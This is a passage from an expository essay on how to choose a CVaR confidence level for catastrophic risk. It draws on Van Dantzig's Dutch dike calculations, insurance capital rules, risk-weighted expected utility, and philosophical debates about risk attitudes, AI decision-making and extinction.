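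This argument supports holding VaR as capital and using CVaR only to measure the resulting cost. To make CVaR the requirement itself, Dhaene and colleagues add two conditions. The requirement must come from a concave distortion function, and it must never be lower than VaR at 1−ε. CVaR at 1−ε is the cheapest requirement that meets both. For an exponential loss with a mean of 1 million and a capital cost of 4 per cent, VaR is 3.22 million and CVaR is 4.22 million. Holding the larger amount to make the requirement coherent raises the total cost by about 9 per cent.

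Dhaene and colleagues also use ε to limit a side effect of coherence. A coherent measure lets two insurers hold less capital after a merger, and the reduction can be too large. In their example, each insurer's loss lies between 0 and 1, and the two losses coincide when they are extreme. The merger lowers the total CVaR at level 0.85 from 1.85 to 1.80 but raises the expected shortfall from about 0.006 to 0.01. They propose requiring that a merger never increase the sum of the expected shortfall and the cost of capital. CVaR at any level of 1−ε or higher always satisfies this requirement.

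### Van Dantzig's dikes

On 1 February 1953 the North Sea flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed the Delta Committee to recommend better defences, and mathematicians in Amsterdam worked on the question of how high the dikes should be. One of them, Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, balanced the cost of higher dikes against the losses from floods. His simplest version makes three assumptions:

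- The annual probability of a flood falls exponentially with the height of the dikes. If it is now p₀, raising the dikes by X metres reduces it to p = p₀e^(−aX). Water levels recorded at the Hook of Holland since 1888 fitted this pattern closely.
- Raising the dikes costs a fixed sum plus k for each metre.
- If the water rises above the dikes, everything in the protected area is lost, at a cost of V. The expected annual loss is pV, and a fund that covers such losses for ever must start with pV/δ, where δ is the discount rate.

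Another metre of dike costs k and reduces the necessary fund by apV/δ. The total cost is lowest when these are equal, which gives

p = kδ/(aV).

For central Holland, Van Dantzig's least favourable plausible values included 42 million guilders per metre for k, 2.6 per metre for a, and 10 billion guilders for V, which he doubled to allow for lives and other losses without a market price. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, net of economic growth, the formula gives a probability of about one in 62,000 a year. His full calculation also allowed for the slow sinking of the land. He concluded that a height of about 6 metres was reasonable, compared with the 3.85 metres the water had reached in 1953.

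The height of the dike is the VaR of the year's highest water level, at level 1−p. The formula sets that level from costs alone. If the damage V doubles, the best p halves, and the expected annual loss pV stays at kδ/a. A more valuable area gets a higher level only because each metre of dike protects more value.

### What became of the calculation

The Delta Committee started from a study of how much worse the 1953 storm could have been, rather than adopting Van Dantzig's result. It chose a water level of 5 metres at the Hook of Holland and assigned it a probability of about one in 10,000 a year. Its final report acknowledged that the economic calculation gave a much higher level. But that calculation assumed total disaster as soon as the water exceeded the chosen height, whereas a real dike might survive a small excess. The Committee also thought nobody could really express human suffering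 and loss of life in money. It used the calculation mainly as a check, concluding that 4.5 metres or less could not be justified economically.

TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* puts the calculated optimum at one in 125,000 a year and attributes the choice of one in 10,000 to later political discussions. Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, describes one in 10,000 as the result of the cost-benefit analysis, but the Committee's own account gives the analysis a smaller role. The Committee accepted about one in 4,000 for several other stretches of coast because less was at stake there, and according to Kind, it ignored the cost of reaching those standards. The river standard of one in 1,250 came from a separate committee in 1993, which considered only that figure and one in 500 because earlier dike works had damaged the landscape.

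Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls Van Dantzig's solution incomplete and wrong when the economy grows. In that solution, each later round of work restores the same flood probability, even though a flood would by then do more damage. Eijgenraam shows that planners should instead keep the expected annual loss within fixed limits, so the flood probability has to fall as wealth increases. He also found that the risk in central Holland had since grown in line with Van Dantzig's pessimistic scenario, which supported the view that a flood probability of one in 10,000 was too lenient there.

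Kind then reported calculations for the whole country, which used a much more detailed model but came close to Van Dantzig's simple formula. If K is the cost of making floods ten times rarer, the formula becomes p = δK/(2.3V). At the official discount rate of 5.5 per cent, this gives one flood in about 42 × V/K years. Kind fitted a line to the results for 73 stretches of dike and got 38 × V/K.

| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Best annual probability, Kind | Best annual probability, simple formula |
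|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Betuwe, between the rivers | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 7,900 |

A flood in Zutphen would do less than a tenth of the damage of one near Rotterdam, but Zutphen's best standard is almost as strict because protection is cheap there. A flood in the Betuwe would do nearly as much damage as one near Rotterdam, but the Betuwe's best standard is much weaker because its long dikes make protection expensive. On this approach, a country that applied one level everywhere would spend too much where protection is expensive and too little where it is cheap.

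Kind's results supported stricter standards along the rivers, but not the general tenfold increase a second Delta Committee recommended in 2008. The government introduced new standards in 2014. It had planned to base them on Kind's analysis and a study of the risk to life, though Kind expected the final decision to be political. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* gives the growth in population and wealth behind the dikes as the main reason for the change, along with better methods of assessing risk. Researchers still take up Van Dantzig's approach, including den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025), who study how to revise the standards in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*.

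### Expected cost contains no aversion to risk

Both calculations minimise an expected cost. A regulator who arrives at 0.96 this way buys protection only as long as the average saving exceeds the price, which requires no aversion to risk. A regulator who also dislikes risk for its own sake needs a higher level, and the costs don't determine how much higher.

Dhaene and colleagues replace the expected shortfall with a proportional hazard measure of the shortfall, with aversion r. The best capital is then VaR at level 1 − ε^r, where ε is the cost of capital. If that cost is 4 per cent, the level is 0.96 for r = 1, 0.989 for r = 1.4 and 0.9984 for r = 2. Raising r from 1 to 2 thus shrinks the tail share by a factor of 25 at the same cost of capital.

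Van Dantzig himself admitted that an expected value ignores the spread of possible losses, and that a country may not face enough comparable disasters for good and bad luck to average out. He used expected values mainly to keep the analysis simple.

A defender of the approach can reply that the price of unprotected loss should already include whatever makes large losses especially bad. Kind calculates such a price for Dutch households, assuming a standard utility function with a relative risk aversion of 4, a flood that costs a household half its consumption, and a government that compensates 75 per cent of the damage. These assumptions add a premium of 8 per cent to material damage, which lowers the best flood probability only slightly. If the government compensated half, the premium would be 41 per cent.

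Without compensation, the same calculation gives a premium of 367 per cent, so each euro of damage would count as about 4.7 euros. For a household that lost 90 per cent of its consumption, each euro would count as about 370 euros. Used as prices in the minimisation formula, these figures correspond to CVaR levels of 0.79 and 0.997. The reply is therefore convincing for a flood in one part of a country, where taxpayers elsewhere can compensate the victims. If a catastrophe struck everyone, nobody could pay compensation, and the level would depend mostly on the utility function rather than on observed costs.

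### Preventing a catastrophe is different from absorbing it

The minimisation formula assumes that a unit of protection cancels a unit of loss, as a cash reserve does for a bank. No reserve can cancel an irreversible catastrophe, such as the permanent loss of a country's land or the death of its people. Useful spending makes such a catastrophe less probable, but the formula does not include this effect. It requires a price for absorbing one more unit of loss, and if nobody can absorb the loss at any price, there is no ratio of prices from which to derive a level.

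Van Dantzig's method offers the best reply, because a dike lowers the probability of a flood rather than paying for the damage. His reasoning applies to any kind of prevention. Suppose spending s reduces the probability of a catastrophe with loss L to p(s), and each unit of loss counts m times as much as a unit of spending. The planner then minimises s + mLp(s). For a rare two-outcome catastrophe, minimising CVaR is the same problem, with m equal to the factor by which CVaR multiplies the catastrophe's probability.

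For example, suppose L is 100 billion dollars and every 100 million dollars spent makes the catastrophe ten times less likely. With m = 1, the best probability of catastrophe is about one in 2,300. With m = 20, which corresponds to CVaR at 0.95, it is about one in 46,000, which costs 130 million dollars more to reach.

This calculation deals with prevention properly, but it no longer produces a CVaR level. The planner first chooses m, which sets the level, and the cost of prevention then determines how far to reduce the probability. A Dutch standard of one in 10,000 therefore does not support using CVaR at 0.9999. The closest thing to a CVaR level in Van Dantzig's work is his doubling of V, which has the same effect on the best probability as a multiplier of 2, or a level of 0.5.

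Irreversibility also affects V. Van Dantzig assumed that the Dutch would repair a broken dike within a year and then face the same risk again. Dropping this assumption barely changes the sum of future losses. If the catastrophe can happen only once, the discounted expected loss falls from pV/δ to pV/(δ+p), a drop of only 0.5 per cent when p is one in 10,000 and δ is 2 per cent. The size of the loss is harder to deal with, because Van Dantzig warned that a large enough flood might leave the country without the means to reclaim its land. Beyond some unknown point the loss would jump, and in the extreme the nation could not continue to exist. He thought it hardly possible to estimate either the probability of this or the loss.

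### Whether the price is easier to settle than the level

A price of 20 and a level of 0.95 express the same assumption, so the derivation is circular unless people can find the price without first deciding how much weight extreme losses deserve. Insurance is the most favourable case, because investors' required return is at least partly observable. But Dhaene and colleagues allow the regulator to set ε below that return, depending on how much weight it gives to the insurer's costs. They also make a judgement when they count each euro of shortfall as exactly one euro.

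Changing the assumed cost of capital or the weight given to unpaid claims can produce almost any level. The 0.995 in Solvency II would follow from a capital cost of 0.5 per cent if each euro of unpaid claims counted as 1 euro, or from a capital cost of 4 per cent if each counted as 8 euros. A regulator who already favoured 0.995 could therefore justify it with either set of assumptions.

With floods, the main difficulty is valuing human life. Van Dantzig considered using what the state already spent to save lives, for instance at railway crossings and in factories, but the amounts varied too much to set a norm. Doubling the material damage of 1953 implies about a million guilders for each life lost. He gives 100,000, apparently an arithmetic error, and regards even that as far too high for a general norm. He concluded that the responsible authorities would have to choose the factor on V more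 or less arbitrarily. Kind used about 7 million euros per life, from a survey of what Dutch households would pay to reduce their risk.

The discount rate is just as contentious. Halving it halves the optimal flood probability, and Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment.

Even so, a price is easier to examine than a level. People can look for evidence about each of its components, such as repairs, lost production and deaths, and they can compare the price with what they pay to avoid similar losses elsewhere.

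Disagreement about the price of damage sometimes hardly matters. In Van Dantzig's model, doubling the price of flood damage raises the best dike height by only ln 2/a, or about 27 centimetres, at a cost of 11 million guilders. Multiplying it by ten adds 89 centimetres and costs 37 million, to protect property worth 10 billion. People whose prices differed tenfold could reasonably agree to build the higher dike. The 80 per cent intervals around Kind's estimates typically span a factor of five, but the main conclusions about which areas needed stricter standards held despite this uncertainty.

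This reply depends on how quickly spending reduces the probability. Each extra metre of dike divides the flood probability by the same factor, so even a large increase in the price justifies only a little more height. If the probability fell only in proportion to 1/s, a tenfold increase in the price would multiply the best spending by about 3.2, and people would have more reason to argue about the price. Van Dantzig had more than sixty years of water levels to support his exponential curve, but he still had to extend it far beyond the highest flood on record.

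## Can people's attitudes to risk settle the level?

Prices can justify protection that costs less than it saves on average. Any extra weight on bad outcomes has to come from an attitude to risk. People show such attitudes when they insure a house or turn down a bet, so an organisation might hope to measure these attitudes and derive a confidence level from them.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

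Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, has two ingredients: the utility of each outcome, which measures how good it is, and its probability. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility adds a third, a risk function r that transforms probabilities. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. With a worse outcome of utility u₁ and a better one of utility u₂, which has probability q, the value is

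u₁ + r(q) × (u₂ − u₁).

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the result is expected utility. If r(q) = q², an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the person would swap it for a certain 26.

In a two-outcome catastrophe the utility is −L with probability p and 0 otherwise. The value is −L + r(1−p) × L, which is −L × [1 − r(1−p)]. A distortion measure puts the same risk at L × g(p), so

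g(p) = 1 − r(1−p).

With r(q) = q², a 1 per cent catastrophe has a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. This is the k = 2 case of the dual power family, for which r(q) = q^k. A convex r, whose slope never falls, corresponds to a concave g, which is the condition for coherence. For CVaR, r(q) is 0 until q reaches α and then rises in a straight line to 1. At level 0.95, a 90 per cent chance of a better result therefore adds nothing to a plan's value.

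The theory measures L in utility, so L should account for how bad a large loss is, leaving g to represent the attitude to risk. An analyst who has already increased L because people dread ruin should not raise the level for the same reason.

The best-known evidence for the third ingredient is a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

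| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) notes that people typically prefer B to A and C to D. Expected utility does not allow both preferences. A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, as do C and D. On the last 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C. Risk-weighted expected utility does allow both preferences. With r(q) = q² and utility equal to the square root of the prize in millions, B is worth 1 and A about 0.992, while C is worth 0.022 and D 0.012.

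### The case for level zero

A defender of expected utility can reply that risk aversion belongs in how we value outcomes. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who prefers a certain £100 to an even chance of £300, although the gamble pays £150 on average. Expected utility theory permits this preference if the first £100 matters more to the person than the next £200. On this view, once an analyst has valued the losses properly, the right level is 0.

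When a catastrophe has a probability of at most 5 per cent, CVaR at level 0.95 gives the same figure as an expected loss that treats the catastrophe as 20 times as bad. We therefore cannot tell from people's choices about one-in-1,000 dangers whether they use a level of 0.95 or think the disaster would be much worse. The two figures differ only above 5 per cent, where CVaR saturates, meaning it stops rising with the probability. Revaluing the loss has practical advantages, because it never saturates and people have to explain what makes the disaster so bad.

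Allais's puzzle is harder to handle this way. One suggestion, which Mogensen traces to Howard Raiffa, is to redescribe the outcomes. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain million feels regret, so that outcome is worse than winning nothing when no sure prize was on offer. Another suggestion is to let people care about chances as well as prizes. Stefansson and Bradley (2019), in *What is risk aversion?*, report objections to both main accounts of risk aversion. Critics say that the orthodox account confuses two kinds of attitude, and that the account with a separate risk function separates attitudes to risk from what people want. But if utility can depend on regret and on chances, expected utility permits so many patterns of choice that "use level zero" gives little guidance.

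The other main argument for level zero is consistency. Pflug and Pichler's examples showed that CVaR at a fixed level can favour one plan today and another tomorrow, whatever happens in between. A related argument, which Wilkinson (2022) examines in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, is that each choice is one of a very long sequence in which good and bad luck average out, so risk-averse theories almost always lead to the same choices as risk-neutral ones. If that is true, risk neutrality seems preferable because it is simpler.

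Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, raises a version of this objection against Buchak. If rational people judge whole courses of action, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives approximately the same recommendations as expected utility theory. If they may judge each choice separately, the theory avoids this result but can no longer be said to describe a steady disposition towards risk.

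Pooling independent risks can greatly reduce the CVaR per risk. Suppose an organisation faces a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 1. Using CVaR at level 0.95, it would pay up to 20 to remove the risk, or 20 times the expected loss. If it faces 10,000 independent risks of this kind and calculates CVaR for the total at the same level, the result is about 12,100, or only 1.2 times the expected loss.

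This is a good reason to stay close to expected loss when losses are frequent and independent, but a weak one when a catastrophe can happen only once or is so large that no number of ordinary successes would offset it. The case for level zero then depends on the claim that the number assigned to the loss already reflects how bad it is.

### What measured choices show

The Allais gambles involve gains. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated probability weights for losses too, from the choices of 25 graduate students. Under their median estimates, a 1 per cent chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.04, and a 50 per cent chance has a weight of about 0.45.

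The weight at 1 per cent implies a multiplier of 4, which corresponds to a CVaR level of about 0.75. The weight at 50 per cent is lower than the probability, which no coherent measure can reproduce, because a concave g that runs from 0 to 1 never falls below p. An organisation that copied these attitudes would therefore have to use a measure that isn't coherent. To keep a coherent measure, it would have to justify retaining people's caution about rare losses while discarding their boldness about common ones.

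An average also hides how much people differ. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a project on how much risk AI systems should take on behalf of their users, describes people's attitudes to risk as diverse and sometimes very strong. It also argues that some methods of measuring these attitudes are much more reliable than others.

### One rescue or a hundred

The same person may be cautious about risk in a single decision and close to risk-neutral across many. Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. She expects many people to choose the first accident, and finds this neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving three were only 34 per cent, going to the second accident would still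 save slightly more lives on average, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

Thoma's other case is a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

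Thoma then considers someone who must decide 100 independent rescues at once and make the same choice each time. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people, while always going to the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. The safe policy now looks unreasonably cautious. So does staying in lane when there are 100,000 decisions about whether to change lanes. Staying kills about 300 people, while changing kills about 200, with only a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250.

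The switching levels show what CVaR would need to match these judgements. For the rescues, the loss is the number of people the team fails to save.

| Decision | Cautious option | Risky option | Level above which CVaR favours caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rescue | save 1 | 50% chance of saving 3 | 0.25 |
| One rescue, worse odds | save 1 | 34% chance of saving 3 | 0.01 |
| One lane change | 0.3% chance of killing 1 | 0.1% chance of killing 2 | 0.998 |
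| 100 rescues | save 100 | save 150 on average | 0.999 |

A person who would both save one for certain and stay in lane needs a level above 0.998. At levels between 0.25 and 0.998, CVaR is consistent with the first judgement but not the second.

In the rescue example, a level of 0.95 supports the cautious choice for one rescue and the risky policy for 100 rescues, which is what most people would want in each case. But a centre would save 100 people if it applied 0.95 to each call separately, and about 150 if it applied 0.95 to the whole policy. People's attitudes fit the level in both cases, so they don't settle whether the centre should apply it to each call or to the whole policy.

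Thoma doesn't treat either attitude as a mistake. She assigns the single decision to the user of a machine and the repeated one to designers or regulators, who control many machines at once. She finds that if designers follow the user's attitude, the total result is almost certainly worse. But if they follow their own, machines will make choices that conflict with considered human judgement, and companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make.

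A regulator who licenses hundreds of similar plants is in the designer's position, and should probably be almost risk-neutral about accidents that are independent and stay local. That reasoning doesn't apply to an accident that could destroy the whole country, or to a design flaw that all the plants share.

### Buchak's limit for choices on behalf of others

Most decisions about catastrophe expose other people to risk, and their attitudes to risk are usually unknown. Buchak, whose view Mogensen sets out in detail, argues that the decision-maker should use the other person's attitude if it is known, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is an acquaintance with an injury that could be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave mild pain from a pulled muscle and moderate pain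 from a spasm. She thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, because we shouldn't gamble with someone else's pain without knowing that they would take the gamble.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, concludes that policies that mainly affect future people should be very cautious, because we cannot know those people's attitudes to risk. She would still give some weight to a policy's better consequences, and she offers her view as an alternative to the Precautionary Principle that takes account of the drawbacks of precaution.

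Buchak suggests that caring about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half is not unreasonable, but is close to the limit of reasonable caution. The worse half then has a weight of 5/6 and the better half 1/6, so r(0.5) = 1/6 and g(0.5) = 5/6.

When the level α is below 0.5, CVaR gives the worse half of cases a weight of 0.5/(1−α). This weight is 5/6 at a level of 0.4, where the tail consists of the worst half of cases and the next tenth. At levels of 0.5 and above, CVaR gives the better half no weight. Buchak's limit therefore excludes the customary 0.95 and every CVaR level from 0.70 to 0.99 in the financial rules.

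A bank could fairly reply that its capital rule governs one part of its business, while its owners still care about profits in ordinary years. The high level then reflects only part of the bank's attitude to risk.

Buchak's figure is a rough intuition, and some people might accept a higher ratio. But even raising the limit from five to 100 would raise the CVaR level only from 0.4 to 0.495. No finite ratio between the weights on the worse and better halves can justify a level of 0.5 or more.

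### One answer does not fix the tail

Other distortion functions can stay within Buchak's limit and still give rare catastrophes far more weight. The table shows each of the five families fitted to g(0.5) = 5/6. The fourth column gives the CVaR level that would put the same weight on a catastrophe with a 1 per cent probability.

| Family | Parameter | Weight at p = 1% | Equivalent CVaR level at 1% | Weight at p = 1 in 100,000 |
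|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | level 0.40 | 0.017 | 0.40 | 0.000017 |
| Dual power | k = 2.58 | 0.026 | 0.61 | 0.000026 |
| Exponential | k = 3.22 | 0.033 | 0.70 | 0.000034 |
| Wang transform | λ = 0.97 | 0.087 | 0.89 | 0.00049 |
| Proportional hazard | aversion 3.80 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.048 |

All five divide the weight between the two halves of the distribution in the same way. But for complete protection against a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening, a person who used proportional hazard would pay up to 0.30 L, about 18 times as much as one who used CVaR. If the chance is one in 100,000, the ratio is about 2,900.

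Someone who accepts coherence and sits exactly at Buchak's limit could give a 1 per cent catastrophe an even wider range of weights, from 0.017 to 0.67. Because g is concave, it cannot lie below the straight line from the origin to the point at 5/6, so the CVaR weight of 0.017 is the lowest possible. It also cannot lie above the line from g(1) = 1 back through the same point, so 0.67 is the highest. This upper line corresponds to a measure that puts two-thirds of its weight on the worst case and one-third on expected loss.

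To learn how people weigh rare disasters, an analyst has to ask them about the events they have least experience with. A small change in their answer also makes a large difference to the multiplier. If someone would pay 0.001 L rather than 0.002 L to remove a one-in-10,000 danger, the multiplier is 10 instead of 20.

### When caution favours extinction

People's attitudes to risk can have disturbing implications when applied to the future of humanity. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2024) examines longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. The usual argument for this view compares expected values. Pettigrew instead uses a theory that gives extra weight to worse outcomes, and finds that it sometimes recommends hastening extinction.

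His illustrative model has four futures, and one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. The last two columns show how much each future contributes to the total, first under expected value and then with r(q) = q^1.5.

| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution, expected value | Contribution, r(q) = q^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
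| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | about 99% | 10¹¹ | about 10¹¹ | about 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |

Suppose an intervention raises the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and reduces the other three probabilities in proportion. Expected value falls by about a billion units, but with the exponent of 1.5, the risk-weighted value rises because the miserable future outweighs the two better ones.

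An exponent of 1.5 gives the worse half of outcomes about 1.8 times the weight of the better half, which is not extreme and is far below Buchak's limit of five. In this model the recommendation reverses at an exponent of about 1.41, mainly because the theory gives very little weight to very unlikely improvements. At 1.5, the weight on the long happy future shrinks by a factor of 316. Extra concern about misery plays only a small part, since the weight on the miserable future grows by half.

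CVaR reacts even more sharply because it leaves out the best cases altogether. Once the level exceeds 0.00001, CVaR omits the long happy future, and the intervention that makes extinction more likely has the better CVaR. This remains true until the level reaches 0.9999999, where the miserable future fills the tail and CVaR stops responding.

The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the long happy future were three times as valuable, or the miserable one a third as likely, extinction would no longer be the preferred option with an exponent of 1.5. Pettigrew takes no position on the conclusion, and he expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it.

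The important assumption in choosing a level is how the planner ranks the outcomes. Without the miserable future in the model, extinction would be the worst outcome, and CVaR would favour preventing it at every level below 0.99. A higher level shifts weight towards whatever the planner ranks worst. People who want a high level because they fear extinction should therefore check whether their model contains anything they consider worse, even if its probability is only one in 10 million.

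Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person need not favour extinction. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting probability from a miserable future to a good or middling one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. They suggest working directly to prevent dangers such as permanent totalitarianism, and this work would also help people alive today. They add that voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation, and that violent routes would probably also make a miserable future more likely. This is a convincing answer to the practical proposal, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the ranking, because a planner who had to choose between the two interventions in Pettigrew's model would still get his result.

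Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which risk aversion makes a useful ability seem harmful. Our civilisation and one on another planet share the same fate, with a 30 per cent chance of dystopia, worth −100 on each planet, and a 70 per cent chance of utopia, worth 100 on each. Extinction is worth 0. A cautious decision-maker rejects this gamble and will end civilisation here whether they act now or wait. Waiting gives an even chance of being able to end it on the other planet too, which should be an advantage to someone who finds the gamble unacceptable. But with r(q) = q², acting now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. Waiting is worth less because it adds a middle outcome, extinction on both planets, which takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia.

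CVaR has the same fault only at levels between 0.40 and 0.55. At 0.5, the gamble is worth −20, so the decision-maker rejects it, but waiting for the chance to stop it on the other planet is worth −30. Above 0.55, waiting is better, as expected. The case counts against deriving the level from a general theory of risk attitudes, because the range in which the theory goes wrong begins exactly at the level that matches Buchak's limit.

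### Whether to defer to other people's caution

Pettigrew's argument also applies to risk-neutral people if they have to adopt the attitudes of those they affect. He would combine those attitudes into one risk function and give the cautious ones extra weight. He imagines a lead hiker, roped to seven others on a dangerous mountain, who can't consult them and must decide whether to go on. Three of the group would rather descend. He thinks the leader should turn back, even though the majority would continue.

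Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's simpler explanation is that people should not impose serious risks of harm on others without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk, and why we may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew has to restrict his principle to harmful risks so that it doesn't rule out the raffle ticket.

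They also question the special treatment of caution. Someone could complain that a decision was too timid or that it was too bold, and Buchak concedes that the asymmetry seems to rest only on intuitions about cases. A more even-handed rule might average the reasonable attitudes. If reasonable values of g(0.5) were spread evenly from 1/2, which is neutral, to Buchak's 5/6, their average would be 2/3, and the matching CVaR level would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. Choosing between a cautious default and an average is a moral decision that more accurate measurements of attitudes would not settle.

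If what matters is consent, the level may be the wrong way to represent it. A company that exposes the public to a small chance of disaster for its own profit wrongs them because they never agreed to it. Raising the company's level from 0.95 to 0.99 gives the disaster more weight, but still gives the public no say in the decision.

### Adding up attitudes across people

Mogensen shows that even if everyone affected has the same attitude to risk, the decision-maker still has to choose whether to apply that attitude to people's total welfare or to apply it to each person separately and then add up the results.

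In his example, two people each have a welfare of 5. The alternative is a coin flip that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both people have the risk function r(q) = q².

| | First person | Second person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coin lands heads | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Coin lands tails | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The total is 11 however the coin lands, so a planner who adds up welfare first sees no risk and flips the coin. For each person, though, the flip is worth 0.25 × 11, or 2.75. Both would rather keep the 5 they have, so a planner who evaluates each person's prospects first does not flip it.

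CVaR produces the same conflict. A government that adds up the damage in each scenario and then calculates CVaR for the total would choose the coin flip at every level. Each of the two people would refuse it at any level above about 0.08 if they applied CVaR to their own welfare. Analysts usually calculate CVaR for total losses, so even a level taken directly from a public survey could lead to decisions the public would reject.

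Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk favours evaluating each person's prospects first, since that is what makes a choice justifiable to each of them. But somebody who cares only about total welfare cannot accept this, because it means rejecting an option that is certain to produce more welfare. Mogensen extends the conflict to other impartial theories that judge an act only by its outcomes.

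Pettigrew accepts that his procedure can override a unanimous preference. He replies that any plausible decision theory will do so if the goal is total welfare, because the coin flip has the higher total whatever happens. Mogensen doesn't dispute this, but argues that a procedure that overrides everyone's attitude to risk can't be justified as respecting those attitudes.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw a different lesson from a similar example, in which two policies offer the same chances of the same pattern of benefits and differ only in who gets what. Both people affected prefer the first policy because of their attitudes to risk, yet an impartial policymaker should find the policies equally good. They think the most promising way to resolve this conflict is to deny that people's preferences about risk show what is in their best interest. If they are right, a government has less reason to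 base its tail level on such preferences, except when it acts as people's elected representative.

### People who may never exist

A decision about human survival also affects who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate this with a person choosing when to have a child. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born ten years later, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the other choice was right.

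Judging each option by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if it were chosen can also favour the worse option. Suppose a child would face a similar gamble in a quiet suburb or a hectic city, but every outcome would be slightly better in the suburb. A child raised in the city would grow up bolder than one raised in the suburb, and would value the gamble more highly. The parent should therefore choose the city, on this approach, even though every outcome is worse there. By the same reasoning, a government could make a dangerous policy rate better by raising a generation that didn't mind danger.

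Mogensen raises a more basic difficulty. In his view, a person who doesn't exist in some outcome has no level of welfare there, not even zero, so their risk-weighted welfare is undefined. He considers grouping outcomes by who exists, calculating each person's risk-weighted welfare within each group, and then applying the risk function again across the groups.

His counterexample has three equally likely states and again uses r(q) = q². Under the first option, total welfare in the three states is 4, 10 and 10. Each state has a different population, so the option's value is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.7. The second option is identical except that the third state contains one more person, with a welfare of 1. The second and third states now have the same population, so the procedure treats them as a single group and applies the risk function to each person in it. The group's value is 5.25. Adding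 a person whose life is worth living, and harming nobody, therefore lowers the value of the whole option from about 6.7 to about 4.6.

The remaining possibility is to count only the attitudes of people who will exist whatever we choose. Mogensen finds this acceptable, but it makes attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the distant future. Attitudes would still matter in a catastrophe that threatened people already alive, and we could at least ask them what risks they would accept.

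## Can a decision avoid resting on one level?

People who disagree about the level can still agree on a decision, as the two directors with levels of 0.8 and 0.99 did. An organisation that can't justify any particular level could therefore check whether its decision depends on the level. If it does, the organisation could look for a rule based on something easier to judge.

### Comparing whole curves

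An analyst can plot CVaR at every level as a curve, which starts at the expected loss and rises to the worst loss. If one option's curve is never above another's, the choice between them doesn't depend on the level.

If an insurer charges the company in the ten-case example 6 million dollars to cover the part of any loss above 8 million, the ten possible losses, including the premium, become 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 14 and 14 million. The company is worse off in eight cases out of ten, but its CVaR is lower at every level.

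| Level | CVaR without insurance | CVaR with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 14 |

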